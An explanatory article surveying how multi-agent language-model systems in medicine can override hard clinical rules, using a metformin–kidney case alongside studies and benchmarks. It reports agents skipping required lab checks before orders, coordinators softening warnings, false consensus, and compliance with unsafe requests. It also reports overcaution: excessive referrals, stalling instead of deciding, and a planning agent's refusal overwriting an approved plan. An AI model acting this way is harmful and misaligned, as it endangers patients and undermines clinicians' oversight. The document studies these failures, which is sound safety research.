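# Keeping language-model agents from overriding clinical rules in medical workflows

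## What are clinical rules, guideline graphs and language-model agents?

A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations on how to diagnose, treat or monitor a medical condition. Professional bodies write guidelines from research evidence, and clinicians use them alongside each drug's official label, which states who may and may not take it. Much of this material is advice, but some of it is rules that nobody treating the patient should break, such as a rule against giving a drug to someone whose kidneys cannot clear it.

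Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which several language models, each with its own task, read a patient's record, discuss the case and propose care. These models can produce a fluent argument for a treatment that a clinical rule forbids. Methods for keeping such systems within the rules come from medical computing, which has run clinical rules as software since the 1980s, and from recent work on language-model agents.

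### Hard rules and soft recommendations

Guidelines are meant to improve care and to reduce variation in practice that differences between patients don't justify, according to the review *Computer-interpretable clinical guidelines*. Nurses and ancillary staff were the early users, and many physicians dismissed guidelines as cookbook medicine until worries about patient safety changed their minds, as *From Clinical Practice Guidelines to Computer-interpretable Guidelines* (2018) recounts. In *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006) cite systematic reviews of randomised trials in which guidelines improved care. They also cite complaints from healthcare professionals that the guidelines on high blood pressure were too complex and too numerous to follow.

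Guidelines and labels contain both hard rules and soft recommendations. A hard rule is a clinical rule that the system must not break. The standard example is an absolute contraindication (a condition that rules a treatment out). A soft recommendation is advice that a clinician may weigh against other considerations.

The label for metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, contains both kinds. The kidneys remove metformin from the body. When they work poorly, the drug accumulates and raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactate in the blood that has killed patients. Doctors gauge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), roughly the volume the kidneys filter in a minute, scaled to a standard body size. In 2016 the US drug regulator, the FDA, switched the metformin thresholds from blood creatinine levels to eGFR because eGFR also accounts for factors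 such as age and sex.

A current US label, A-S Medication Solutions' *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use* (2026), contraindicates the drug below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. If a patient already takes metformin and their eGFR drops below 45, the clinician should weigh the benefit of continuing against the risk; if it drops below 30, treatment stops. The same measurement and the same feared harm therefore lead to a hard rule below 30 and soft recommendations between 30 and 45. Another manufacturer's label, reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Metformin Hydrochloride*, has the same kidney thresholds, but its June 2026 revision added mitochondrial diseases to the risk factors in the boxed warning. Even long-established drug labels change, so any software copy has to be updated with them.

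### A patient with two kidney values

A hypothetical patient has type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 27, but an old referral letter in the record gives the eGFR as 52. A system of agents has to propose treatment, and metformin is an obvious candidate.

A rule is active when the patient's current data meet its conditions, so the active rules depend on which eGFR value the system treats as current. At 27, the contraindication is active. At 52, neither the contraindication nor the advice against starting metformin would be active. The only kidney threshold on the label that would still matter is the one for scans with injected iodine contrast, for which patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60 should pause the drug.

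An override is any step that stops an active rule from governing the output or action, whether or not an agent intended it. An agent overrides the rule if it argues that 27 is close enough to 30 and that this patient's blood sugar justifies the risk. It also overrides the rule if it copies 52 from the letter into a summary, even if the contraindication never came up in its reasoning. The definition covers both cases because the patient gets the same tablets either way.

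### Clinical rules as software

Software cannot apply a guideline's prose directly. It needs a patient state, which is the structured set of facts on which the rules operate: a diagnosis, a list of current drugs, an eGFR with its date and unit. It also needs the guideline in a form it can run. An executable guideline graph is a guideline written as nodes, which hold conditions and decisions, and edges, which determine what follows from each. In a graph of the metformin advice, one node would test whether the eGFR is below 30. Its "yes" edge would lead to a decision that excludes the drug, and its "no" edge to a further test at 45. A rule executor is the ordinary deterministic software that evaluates the graph on a patient state. It involves no language model, and the same patient state always produces the same result. (Turning a long guideline into such a graph is a hard task of its own.)

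All this is decades older than language models. By the mid-1980s, several American hospitals had improved care with computer systems that applied medical rules to patient data. But each hospital wrote its rules in its own way, so moving a tested rule to another hospital took almost as much work as building it. In June 1989, participants in a workshop at Columbia University's Arden Homestead conference centre set out to design a common language, which they named the Arden Syntax.

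*The arden syntax for medical logic modules* (Pryor and Hripcsak, 1993) describes the resulting format, in which each module holds the logic for a single decision: the event that triggers it, the data to fetch, the condition to test and the action to take, typically a message to a clinician. Its example of a suitable rule, nearly the same as the metformin case, alerts a physician who orders an aminoglycoside, a type of antibiotic, for a patient whose laboratory values indicate poor kidney function.

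They also anticipated the problem with the referral letter. A physician who finds that the last potassium result is four years old will not use it, and one who sees a potassium of 56.6 millimoles per litre will suspect a laboratory error. When a module queries a database, no physician checks the result, so whoever writes the module must foresee every such problem for every query.

An Arden module covers one decision at a time, whereas the PROforma language describes care that unfolds over weeks or months and involves several people. *Recollections of John Fox* (Wyatt, 2022) counts PROforma among the British AI scientist's best-known work. A PROforma process consists of four types of task. An action is a request that someone do something, an enquiry is a request for data, a decision is a choice among candidates with logical arguments attached to each, and a plan groups other tasks together.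 Sutton and colleagues used PROforma for a system in six community pharmacies. Pharmacists measured patients' blood pressure, the software recommended when each patient should return or whether the medication needed changing, and a general practitioner with authority to prescribe made any change. If a patient needed more than one drug, the doctor chose the second. PROforma could have encoded that choice too, but the team left it out because it thought the people involved would trust the system more readily if doctors kept the detailed decisions.

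Both languages could express the medical logic well enough, but they were held back, mostly by problems outside that logic. Hospitals stored their data under different names and in different structures, so the Arden Syntax let each site write its own database links inside curly braces. Every hospital that borrowed a module had to rewrite those links. *Evolution of the Arden Syntax* (Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues, 2018) points out that this "curly braces problem" affects any format for sharing clinical rules.

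Another difficulty was that the designers had wanted clinicians to write and check the modules, but hospitals employed programmers and knowledge engineers (specialists who turn expert knowledge into code) to do it. They asked for loops and complex data structures, which made the language more powerful but harder for doctors to read. Sutton and colleagues had a similar problem with PROforma. They found its diagrams inconvenient for discussing the guideline, so they first drew the guideline in a general-purpose software notation and then translated it into PROforma.

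PROforma was used in more research projects than clinics. The Arden Syntax was adopted more widely: several large vendors built it into their products, many healthcare organisations used it, and its standards body published version 3.0 in October 2023, according to LIMSWiki's *Arden syntax*. These systems depended on structured data, so they couldn't interpret prose such as referral letters. Language models read prose well, which is a large part of why researchers have returned to executable guidelines.

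### Language-model agents and their roles

A language-model agent is a language model that is given a task, information and usually tools, and chooses its own next steps. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes the process as a loop in which the agent acts towards a goal, receives the result and revises its plan. In many systems, the model only emits structured requests, such as to look up a laboratory value or enter a prescription, and the surrounding software executes them and returns the results. The action boundary is the point between a proposed action and its execution, where a check can block the action. Ahn suggests grading agents by the actions available to them. An agent that chooses among approved calculators carries a different risk from one that writes orders, even if both run on the same model.

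Under this definition, a chatbot that answers a medical question in a single response is not an agent. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and still includes 223 studies. Most of that work is limited to benchmarks and controlled evaluations, and far less is in clinical use.

A multi-agent system puts several agents on the same case. Often a single model runs all of them, with different instructions for each. The agents differ in role, which is what each may read, conclude, say and do. Clinical systems are usually arranged like a hospital team. A record reader turns notes and test results into a summary or a patient state. Specialists, such as one for diabetes and one for kidney disease, each assess the case from their own field. A critic looks for mistakes, and a coordinator assigns the work and assembles the answer.

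Xu and colleagues describe working examples of most of these. Infherno converts free-text notes into standardised records. TrustEHRAgent estimates its confidence in its output and declines to answer when that confidence is low. Such a deliberate refusal to recommend is called abstention, and it usually comes with referral to a person. The agents mostly exchange free-form reasoning between reading the record and giving an answer. This is unrestricted text in which a model works towards a conclusion or argues with other agents.

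*MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023), an early design of this type, seeks agreement among simulated experts before answering a question. A prompt casts the model as experts from several fields, each of whom writes an analysis. The model merges the analyses into a report, and the experts vote on it. Any expert who votes no proposes a change, the model revises the report, and the experts vote again. The process ends when everyone votes yes or after five rounds, and a final agent answers the question from the report. On nine sets of medical questions, GPT-4 averaged 86.7% correct with this method, against 80.6% when it answered directly. The discussion accounts for little of the gain. On US licensing-exam questions, accuracy rose from 55% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 62% with the separate expert analyses, 65% with the merged report, and 67% once the experts could vote and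 revise.

The voting procedure matters more for rule-keeping than the scores do. A contraindication enters the process only if an expert raises it. It then counts as that expert's opinion, which the model may keep or soften when it rewrites the report. If the fifth vote also fails, the model revises the report once more, and no expert votes on that version.

*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) varies the size of the team with the complexity of the case. A moderator agent first rates the case as low, moderate or high in complexity, and a recruiter agent assembles the doctor agents. A single primary-care agent answers simple cases without further review. A group of specialist agents discusses moderate cases over several rounds, with feedback from the moderator when they disagree. For the most complex cases, a series of teams write reports, each building on the last. A decision-maker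 agent gives the final answer. The system had the best accuracy on seven of ten medical benchmarks. Adding both the moderator's review and outside medical knowledge raised the accuracy of group discussions by 11.8% on average.

That first rating is also a model's judgement, and it determines how much scrutiny the case receives. Kim and colleagues give stable chronic illness as a typical low-complexity case. A moderator that used the 52 from the old letter could reasonably rate the diabetes patient's case as low-complexity, and a single agent would then decide about metformin without another agent to check the decision.

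Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* that designs like these organise the model in different ways but all leave the guideline decision to it. In their own system, the model reads the record and writes up the plan, while a rule executor makes the decisions that the guideline defines. Ahn argues for a similar split, in which validated tools do the exact computation and clinicians remain accountable for the outcome.

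Neither proposal makes the split obvious in a particular case. Once the current eGFR is known to be 27, deciding whether it excludes metformin takes no judgement. Establishing that 27 is the current value means reading a laboratory table and a letter and noticing that one is older. Choosing another drug means weighing soft recommendations against what this patient wants and can tolerate. If the two kidney values had no dates, someone might have to order a new test first. The system's designer has to decide whether the model, the rules or a person should make each of these decisions.

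## In what ways can an agent override a rule that applies to the patient?

An active rule can fail at seven points between the patient's record and a treatment order. The agent that reads the record may pick up the wrong facts. A model may have the rule in its prompt and still make a decision that breaks it. Specialist agents may judge that the rule doesn't suit the case, or they may debate and settle on an answer that hides a disagreement about the facts. A coordinator may lose the rule's warning when it combines their reports, and the agent that writes the plan may leave the warning out. An agent with access to the ordering system may place an order that no software checks.

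The diabetes patient's current eGFR is 27, so metformin is contraindicated throughout. A failure at any of these points can put the drug back into the plan, although a later step sometimes catches the error.

### Reading the record

If the record reader copies 52 from the old referral letter into the patient state, no later step looks wrong, and even a rule executor would allow metformin.

Agents that work with long records often confuse old facts with current ones. Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*, cite an error analysis of eight systems in which outdated evidence was the most common type of error for seven. In one case, three systems asked for the latest laboratory result returned an earlier one from the same admission. Many systems search a record by similarity of meaning, so a question about kidney function matches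 an old eGFR as closely as a new one. Haghifam and colleagues built a memory that moves facts into a separate history store once newer entries supersede them. The gain was small with a strong model. On one set of questions about patients' current state, GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with this memory and 62% with the raw record.

A misreading also tends to survive the discussion meant to correct it. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran an automated auditor alongside six medical multi-agent systems on 14,400 benchmark cases. In 17% of cases, an agent stated a fact or a visual finding that the source didn't support. Agents made most of these errors at the first reading, and later agents often built on them without going back to the source. In one pathology case, an agent chose the right answer but mistook the specimen label for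 a surgical clamp. In the discussion that followed, the agents elaborated on the imaginary operation and unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. The rates are rough because the auditor also makes mistakes. In a validation sample, medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged.

Two agents can also work from different versions of the same patient's record. This happened in PharmMesh, an experimental system in which six agents prepare a care plan for a pharmacist. The system ran 81 times on four synthetic patients in February and March 2026, and its developer's log of failures has 31 entries from that period. In one, the agent assigned to challenge the care plan saw "N/A" for the patient's social history, while the agent that wrote the plan had the actual history. The code that summarised the record for the challenger didn't recognise that category of data. If the same thing happened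 to the eGFR, the challenger would have no basis for objecting to metformin.

In another entry, the model calculated a patient's age from the date of birth as 85 in one run and 86 in another. The developer had already written a function to compute ages exactly, but had never connected it to the agents.

### Applying the rule

Even if the patient state contains the correct value, 27, nothing forces the model to follow a rule that exists only as text in a prompt. The model can quote the label accurately and still recommend metformin because the patient's blood sugar is high.

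An agent can't apply a rule reliably unless the rule's text reaches its prompt. One PharmMesh patient had severe kidney disease and took digoxin, a heart drug that the kidneys clear. The knowledge base held dosing tables for this situation, but the similarity search ranked other passages higher, so the agents never received the tables.

Even with the right records, an agent can override a rule without disputing it, by getting the patient's diagnosis wrong. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in electronic health records, includes the case of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands produce too little cortisol because of a fault in the pituitary's signals. Her body still makes aldosterone, the hormone that regulates salt. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the relevant records but used a raised renin level to reclassify her condition as Addison's disease, in which the adrenal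 glands themselves fail. It then recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone. The drug fits Addison's disease, but she didn't need it, and it can cause high blood pressure and fluid overload.

A model can also correctly conclude that a case fails the criteria and then make the wrong decision. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) documents this error as "approval prior bias." In the metformin case, a model would note an eGFR below 30 and still prescribe the drug.

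*RealICU* (2026) found a related problem in intensive care, where agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the full standard treatment before ruling out contraindications. One system running on GPT-5.4 scored more than 20 percentage points higher on recommended actions than a simpler system that retrieved passages from the record, but its score for harmful recommendations was also about twice as high (0.473 versus 0.234).

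### Judging whether the rule fits

Some designs use software to match rules to the patient, then ask specialist agents whether each rule really applies. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, VerClin, which drops a formally matched guideline if every assigned specialty agent rejects it. A filter like this can remove a contraindication as easily as optional advice. If the diabetes and kidney agents both decide that a stable reading of 27 is close enough to a threshold of 30, no later agent will see the rule.

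The filter depends on choosing the right specialists and on each one contributing relevant knowledge. Zhu and colleagues found that agents failed to contribute knowledge appropriate to their role in 43% of cases. When the system chose the roles itself, 23% of the assignments didn't match the task. MedAgents, for instance, assigned specialists in radiology, internal medicine and surgery, but no pathologist, to interpret a slide of cervical tissue. A team could likewise vote on the metformin rule without a kidney specialist.

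### Debating the case

Designers usually treat agreement among agents after a debate as a sign that the answer is reliable. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether agents that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons. To illustrate the problem, they describe three agents that all correctly choose atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give mutually incompatible explanations of how the drug works.

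In the experiment, three copies of a model answered a question independently, exchanged answers and reasoning, and answered again. The majority answer became the system's answer. Wang and Yang used 500 licensing-exam questions from MedQA and 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, which has more answer options and includes reasoning written by experts. The main model was Qwen 2.5 72B, and they repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 of the MedThink-Bench questions. In a control, the copies voted without communicating.

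Software scored the reasoning of the agents that had voted for the winning answer. It split their explanations into steps and, for each pair of agents, compared every step in one explanation with every step in the other. A pair of steps scored −1 if a language classifier judged them contradictory. Otherwise, the score was the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The software kept each step's highest score, averaged these scores in both directions and then over all pairs of agents, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. Wang and Yang also reported contradictions and similarity separately.

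They then tried a structured debate. Each agent had to state a specific claim and name the medical fact that supported it. In the second round it also had to agree with, disagree with or extend a particular claim by another agent. The results with Qwen were:

| Questions and format | Contradictory steps, before → after debate | Similarity, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, ordinary debate | 10.4% → 3.5% | 0.801 → 0.787 |
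| MedThink-Bench, ordinary debate | 14.4% → 5.4% | 0.801 → 0.769 |
| MedQA, structured debate | 11.7% → 9.8% | 0.835 → 0.912 |
| MedThink-Bench, structured debate | 13.7% → 12.7% | 0.836 → 0.914 |

Ordinary debate removed contradictions but did not make the agents' reasons more similar. Wang and Yang think the agents deleted disputed steps without replacing them with steps they agreed on. Some agents also adopted the majority's answer without any reasoning. On MedThink-Bench, the explanations covered 8.6 percentage points less of the experts' reasoning than under independent voting. Accuracy barely changed on either set of questions.

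Compared with independent voting, ordinary debate made no clear difference to the overall alignment score on MedQA. On MedThink-Bench, it lowered the score by 0.30 standard deviations with Qwen and by 1.32 with Llama, though on only 100 questions.

The fall in contradictions is also less certain, because the analysis leaves out questions with no majority answer. These made up about 15% of MedQA questions after ordinary debate, up from 0.4%. When Wang and Yang made worst-case assumptions about them, contradictions were more common than under independent voting. The evidence for the fall in similarity is stronger, because similarity fell even among the easier questions that remained.

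In the metformin case, one agent might vote for the drug because it read 52, and another because it considers 27 close enough to 30. The vote is unanimous, but the agents disagree about the deciding fact. A structured debate would probably reveal both numbers. Among the 50 correctly answered cases with the lowest alignment on each benchmark, conflicting premises rose under the structured format from 2 to 12 on MedQA and from 1 to 15 on MedThink-Bench, most likely because vaguer text had hidden them. But the format doesn't establish which premise is true. If both agents had read 52, their reasoning would align perfectly. Accuracy was lower under the structured format, by 2.4 points with Qwen and 6 with Llama, although neither difference was statistically significant.

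### Combining the reports

The kidney agent may write that metformin is contraindicated at an eGFR of 27, and the coordinator may summarize this as "monitor renal function". The summary still mentions the kidneys, but the rule against using metformin has become a recommendation to monitor them.

Zhu and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which three specialists chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes. The coordinator labeled the differences as variations in terminology and never determined which rule was defensible.

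Coordinators also gave weight to job titles. In 29% of cases, the system treated an agent's role as enough to justify its view. When one team reviewed a pelvic scan, two specialists kept to one answer, but the coordinator followed the agent labelled "Radiology" and chose a different one. The problem rose from 35% of first-round syntheses to 69% of third-round ones. A kidney specialist's title might protect the metformin rule, but the diabetes agent's title could also lead the coordinator to override it.

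A majority of agents can also override a single agent's warning. The systems suppressed a correct minority view in 5% of cases overall, but in 17% to 19% of cases at the synthesis and decision steps of the second and third rounds.

In PharmMesh, some warnings changed or vanished as they passed between agents. The challenger had classified its objection, but the coordinator worked from a yes-or-no safety flag and invented the type of conflict, producing three different labels in four runs of the same case. In another entry, the software that read the challenger's verdict searched for the word "dissent", found it in an explanation and recorded an agreement as a disagreement. The same software rated any objection it didn't recognise as medium urgency when it should have given the highest rating.

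At first, the challenger's verdict alone set the urgency of a case, and agreement with the care plan meant the lowest urgency. The challenger agreed in 6 of 16 runs for a synthetic patient with a toxic digoxin level, low potassium, a slow heartbeat and disturbed vision. Better drafts from the planning agent could make this worse, because they gave the challenger less to object to. When the drafts improved, the system rated a high-risk patient with badly outdated laboratory results as routine.

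### Writing the plan

The final text may omit the contraindication even after the team accepts it. If the plan recommends another drug without explaining why metformin is excluded, the next doctor might start metformin. VerClin, for example, instructs its final model to include the accepted guidance, but no software checks that it does.

The most serious omission in the PharmMesh log concerns a patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents clotting, who had fallen and developed neurological symptoms. The possible diagnoses in such a case should always include bleeding in the brain. The reasoning agent listed it in some runs and omitted it in others, on identical data, so one correct run did not show that the next would be safe. The developer added a test that fails any output without a term such as "hemorrhage" or "subdural". The test catches outputs that don't mention bleeding, but it would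 pass one that dismisses the possibility of a haemorrhage.

Revision can delete warnings that an earlier draft contained. In one PharmMesh run, technical messages ended up in a list of clinical violations and triggered a pointless request for changes. The planning agent refused, and its refusal overwrote an approved care plan of more than 91,000 characters.

An agent can override a rule during a writing task that doesn't look like a clinical decision. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a multi-agent diagnostic system, gives the example of translating instructions to take loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5°C. Loperamide is contraindicated when diarrhoea comes with fever. A faithful translation would pass on the dangerous advice, because the original contains no warning. An agent that turned the old referral letter into a patient leaflet could likewise repeat unsafe advice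 to take metformin.

A second model used as a judge may fail to detect omissions. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which language-model judges detected added or altered content but were close to chance on omissions.

### Placing the order

If an agent can order metformin directly and no rule checks the order before it goes through, the other agents' conclusions don't bind it. It may order the drug against those conclusions, or before anyone has looked up the patient's eGFR.

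Ghafouri's experiment shows that a skipped check can easily go unnoticed. Ghafouri copied correct runs on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents retrieve results and submit orders in a simulated health record, and planted one error in each copy. In 38 copies, the error removed the laboratory check required before an order but left the order in place. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38. Judges that saw only the final answer couldn't detect the error either, because the answer hadn't changed. The errors were artificial, so they don't show how often agents skip such checks, but the grader's failure to catch them means that a good benchmark score is weak evidence that agents perform the checks.

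Developers can also remove an existing check. PharmMesh's developer accidentally removed a safety test for the interaction between warfarin and a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, while reorganising the code.

### Error, persuasion and deliberate exceptions

An error at any of these points can defeat a rule. Most of the PharmMesh entries are errors, and conventional software caused many of them. Better reasoning by the agents would not have restored the missing social history or the deleted drug test.

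An agent can be persuaded to override a rule only if someone else's conclusion reaches it. Persuasion matters most when specialists debate and when a coordinator combines their reports, but documents can also sway an agent that reads a record, applies a rule, writes a plan or places an order. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with long-term memory, includes scenarios in which an agent recalls that a drug worked before and recommends it again without checking for contraindications. An old note that the diabetes patient "did well on metformin" could lead an agent to make the same mistake.

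Persuasion can also make a checker less accurate. When Ghafouri's judges saw the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and the laboratory results, their ability to detect misreported clinical values fell by 0.18 on a scale where 1 means perfect discrimination. They could see the true values in both conditions.

An agent makes a deliberate exception only when it is aware of the rule and departs from it. An agent that misses the newer eGFR when reading the record has not made an exception. An agent can make one when it applies the rule, judges whether it fits, debates it, summarises it, writes the plan or places the order. *RealICU* describes an unusual case in which the agent prepared exceptions in advance. It stored about six hypotheses per patient, and 80% of them contained anticipatory exceptions, which pushed it towards rescue treatment even when the current evidence was weak. Removing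 the stored hypotheses raised its score on recommended actions from 0.526 to 0.601 with one model. The agent had in effect persuaded itself, so persuasion and exception-making can overlap.

Departing from guidance is sometimes right, and a model can also be too rigid. *MDIA* summarises an evaluation of medication reviews in British general practice, apparently *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025). The model detected clinical issues with 100% sensitivity but resolved only 46.9% completely, mainly because it didn't adapt guidelines to the patient's circumstances. *MDIA* also cites an evaluation across 16 specialties in which safety scores were lowest on absolute contraindications and drug interactions. The two evaluations tested different systems, but together they suggest that making a model stricter about everything would be a poor remedy.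 For example, if the diabetes patient already took metformin and had an eGFR of 40, a model that automatically stopped the drug would be enforcing a rule that isn't on the label.

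## How often do models break clinical rules when left to reason freely?

In four studies from 2026, the rates of failures like these ranged from zero to about 90%, depending on the model and on what each study counted as a violation. The violations were treating a patient who needed a specialist, choosing a cancer treatment before the necessary information was available, obeying an unsafe instruction, and rating an emergency as less than urgent. All four studies tested models working alone, so the rates exclude errors that agents introduce when they debate or summarise one another's reports.

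### Patients who needed a referral

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a general practice using 2,428 real consultation records that two senior physicians had checked. One language model plays the patient, who may be impatient, confused or inclined to play down symptoms. The model under test has ten turns to ask questions, examine the patient and order tests. It then either refers the patient or diagnoses and treats them. Referral counts as abstention, because the model declines to manage the case itself.

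The study models the consultation as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions made under limits. At each step, the agent uses its policy, π, to choose an action based on the current state, which is everything the consultation has revealed so far. The action leads to a new state. Correct diagnoses and treatments earn reward, while missed referrals and expensive tests incur costs, which are totalled separately. The aim is to maximise J_R(π), the expected total reward, while keeping J_C(π), the expected total of each cost, at or below a limit ε.

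A more common design subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation. An agent trained this way can offset a missed referral with enough correct diagnoses, much as it might treat better blood sugar control as outweighing a kidney contraindication. A separate limit on violations prevents this offsetting. But the limit applies to an average over many patients, so unless it is zero, it still allows some violations that a hard rule would forbid.

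Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 485 cases, 201 of which needed referral. Software kept the models from taking steps out of order, such as treating before diagnosing, but nothing stopped them from treating a patient they should have referred. Results for six of the models were:

| Model | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 67.2% | 27.8% |
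| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 47.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Huatuo-o1 72B | 62.3% | 39.3% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 77.1% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 40.3% | 71.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that even the most diagnostically accurate models violated safety constraints in over half of high-risk cases. That is true of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second most accurate, violated them in slightly under half. The two models that missed the fewest referrals also sent away most of the patients they could have treated.

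Treating every patient and never referring would have been correct in 58.6% of the cases. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, at 60.2%, and it seldom referred anyone. Either the models are very poor at judging when to refer a patient, or they apply a different standard from the physicians, which probably accounts for some of the misses. The prompt told models to refer when primary care was unsafe or insufficient but didn't list the findings that require referral, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their referral norms are specific to the institution. A violation here therefore means that the model departed from the referral decision in the record, not that it broke a written rule it had been given.

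A wider choice of actions also made the models worse at diagnosis. They did better on the same cases when they had all the findings at the start and could only diagnose and treat than when they had to gather the evidence themselves. The full set of six actions lowered diagnostic accuracy by up to 21 percentage points. The option to order tests lowered it by 7 points on average by itself.

The study then trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in two ways. The ordinary method combined the reward and penalties into one number. The constrained method gave each penalty its own weight and adjusted that weight during training depending on whether the model exceeded the limit. Before training, the model missed 89.6% of referrals. Ordinary training reduced that to 83.6% and constrained training to 82.1%, a difference of about three patients out of 201. The gap was larger for diagnosis, where accuracy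 rose from 40.4% to 48.5% with ordinary training and to 52.2% with constrained training.

The improvement is clearest in the case of a patient with blood in the stool. Both the original and the trained model found an irregular rectal mass, but the original model diagnosed cancer and tried to treat it in general practice, while the trained one referred the patient immediately. However, Chen and colleagues had to cap the weight on safety to keep training stable, so the penalty for a missed referral was again finite.

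Fever triage has a firmer standard because published guidelines specify how urgent each condition is. For *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) wrote 200 synthetic cases based on statistics from 1,200 consultations at Nigerian primary health centres. In each case, a model had to decide whether to treat the patient at the centre, refer them that day or refer them immediately.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rated 77 of the 100 emergencies "today". An earlier version of the benchmark would have missed these errors because it counted an emergency as safe if the model referred the patient at all. By that measure, all three models scored 100%.

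The two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, sent every emergency for immediate care, but each got only 5 of the 60 intermediate cases right. Sonnet escalated 51 of the 60, and it also referred nearly half the patients whom the health centre could have treated. Unnecessary referrals also do harm where hospitals are close to full. Gabriel and Olawuyi weighted the errors for three kinds of health system, and a different model scored best in each. When missed emergencies mattered most, a program that always answered "refer now" beat all three models.

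Both authors work for Iyawo Health, which runs a triage platform. Their summary lists Llama 3.3 70B as systematically downgrading emergencies, although it downgraded none, so the raw counts are more dependable than the labels. Because the models could give only a one-sentence rationale, the test measured quick judgements more than free-form reasoning.

In these two studies, Sonnet 4.6 missed most of the necessary referrals in the simulated general practice but referred far too many patients in the Nigerian cases. A hospital could not have predicted either result from the other, so it would have to measure a model's caution using the hospital's own task and prompt.

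ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, may also fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases, according to an evaluation described in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

### Knowing the next step and taking it

When a model fails to refer a patient, we can't tell from that alone whether it overlooked the danger or recognised it and treated the patient anyway. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what models know from what they do in cancer care. They gave nine models 1,586 decisions drawn from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, and 419 published cases of colorectal cancer. Ordinary software, not a language model, scored the answers.

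In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it. In these cases, models more often failed to commit to a treatment than overrode a contraindication, such as by prescribing metformin after noting an eGFR below 30. The mismatch was most common in cautious models, especially Qwen 3.6-Plus. Typically, the guideline allowed two or three drug regimens, and the model named the right one but then asked for more information instead of choosing it. In other cases, it identified the biomarker that should settle the choice but still listed several regimens. Either response may delay treatment.

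Mentioning the right regimen is also weak evidence that a model can identify it, because a model that lists three regimens will often include the right one anyway.

Research on illogical requests examines a failure closer to the metformin error. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* found that models such as GPT-4 consistently complied with requests that would produce false medical information, even though they had the knowledge to recognize the problem. Further training improved their responses to such requests.

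Zhang and colleagues also measured the opposite failure, acting too soon. They labeled an answer "unsafe overreach" if the model acted when the guideline required it to stop for more information, and "premature commitment" if it picked a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. Together, the two labels accounted for 20.6% of guideline items for GPT-5.5, 20.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and between 4.2% and 7.7% for the other seven models.

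GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also chose to proceed, or to send the patient down another pathway, in 27% and 33% of items, compared with 5% to 9% for the other models. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro Preview, cases of overreach rose from 56 to 158, premature commitments rose from 48 to 173, and decisions to stop and ask for evidence fell from 155 to 4. The score on the guideline items dropped from 23.0% to 15.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute these changes to tuning for agentic work, which is plausible, but they compared finished models and didn't vary the training.

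Caution also had a drawback. Some items required the model to move the patient to another part of the guideline, for instance when breast cancer has spread to the brain. GPT-5.5 did best on these items but got only 14% right, and six of the nine models scored below 3%. GPT-5.5's overall guideline score of 30.2% was statistically indistinguishable from those of four cautious models, so its decisiveness seems to have affected which mistakes it made more than how many.

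Caution did not prevent contraindicated treatment either. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the seven cautious models, had the highest guideline score, 37.2%. Yet it recommended at least one drug that the reference answer ruled out in 6.0% of the colorectal cases, more than any other model. This is the closest measure in the four studies to a count of broken hard rules. It is imperfect because the reference answer was the treatment the patient actually received, and doctors tend to publish unusual cases.

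Two oncologists agreed with the software on 93% of a sample of its verdicts. They rated answers as correct, partly correct or wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the labels for particular failures are accurate.

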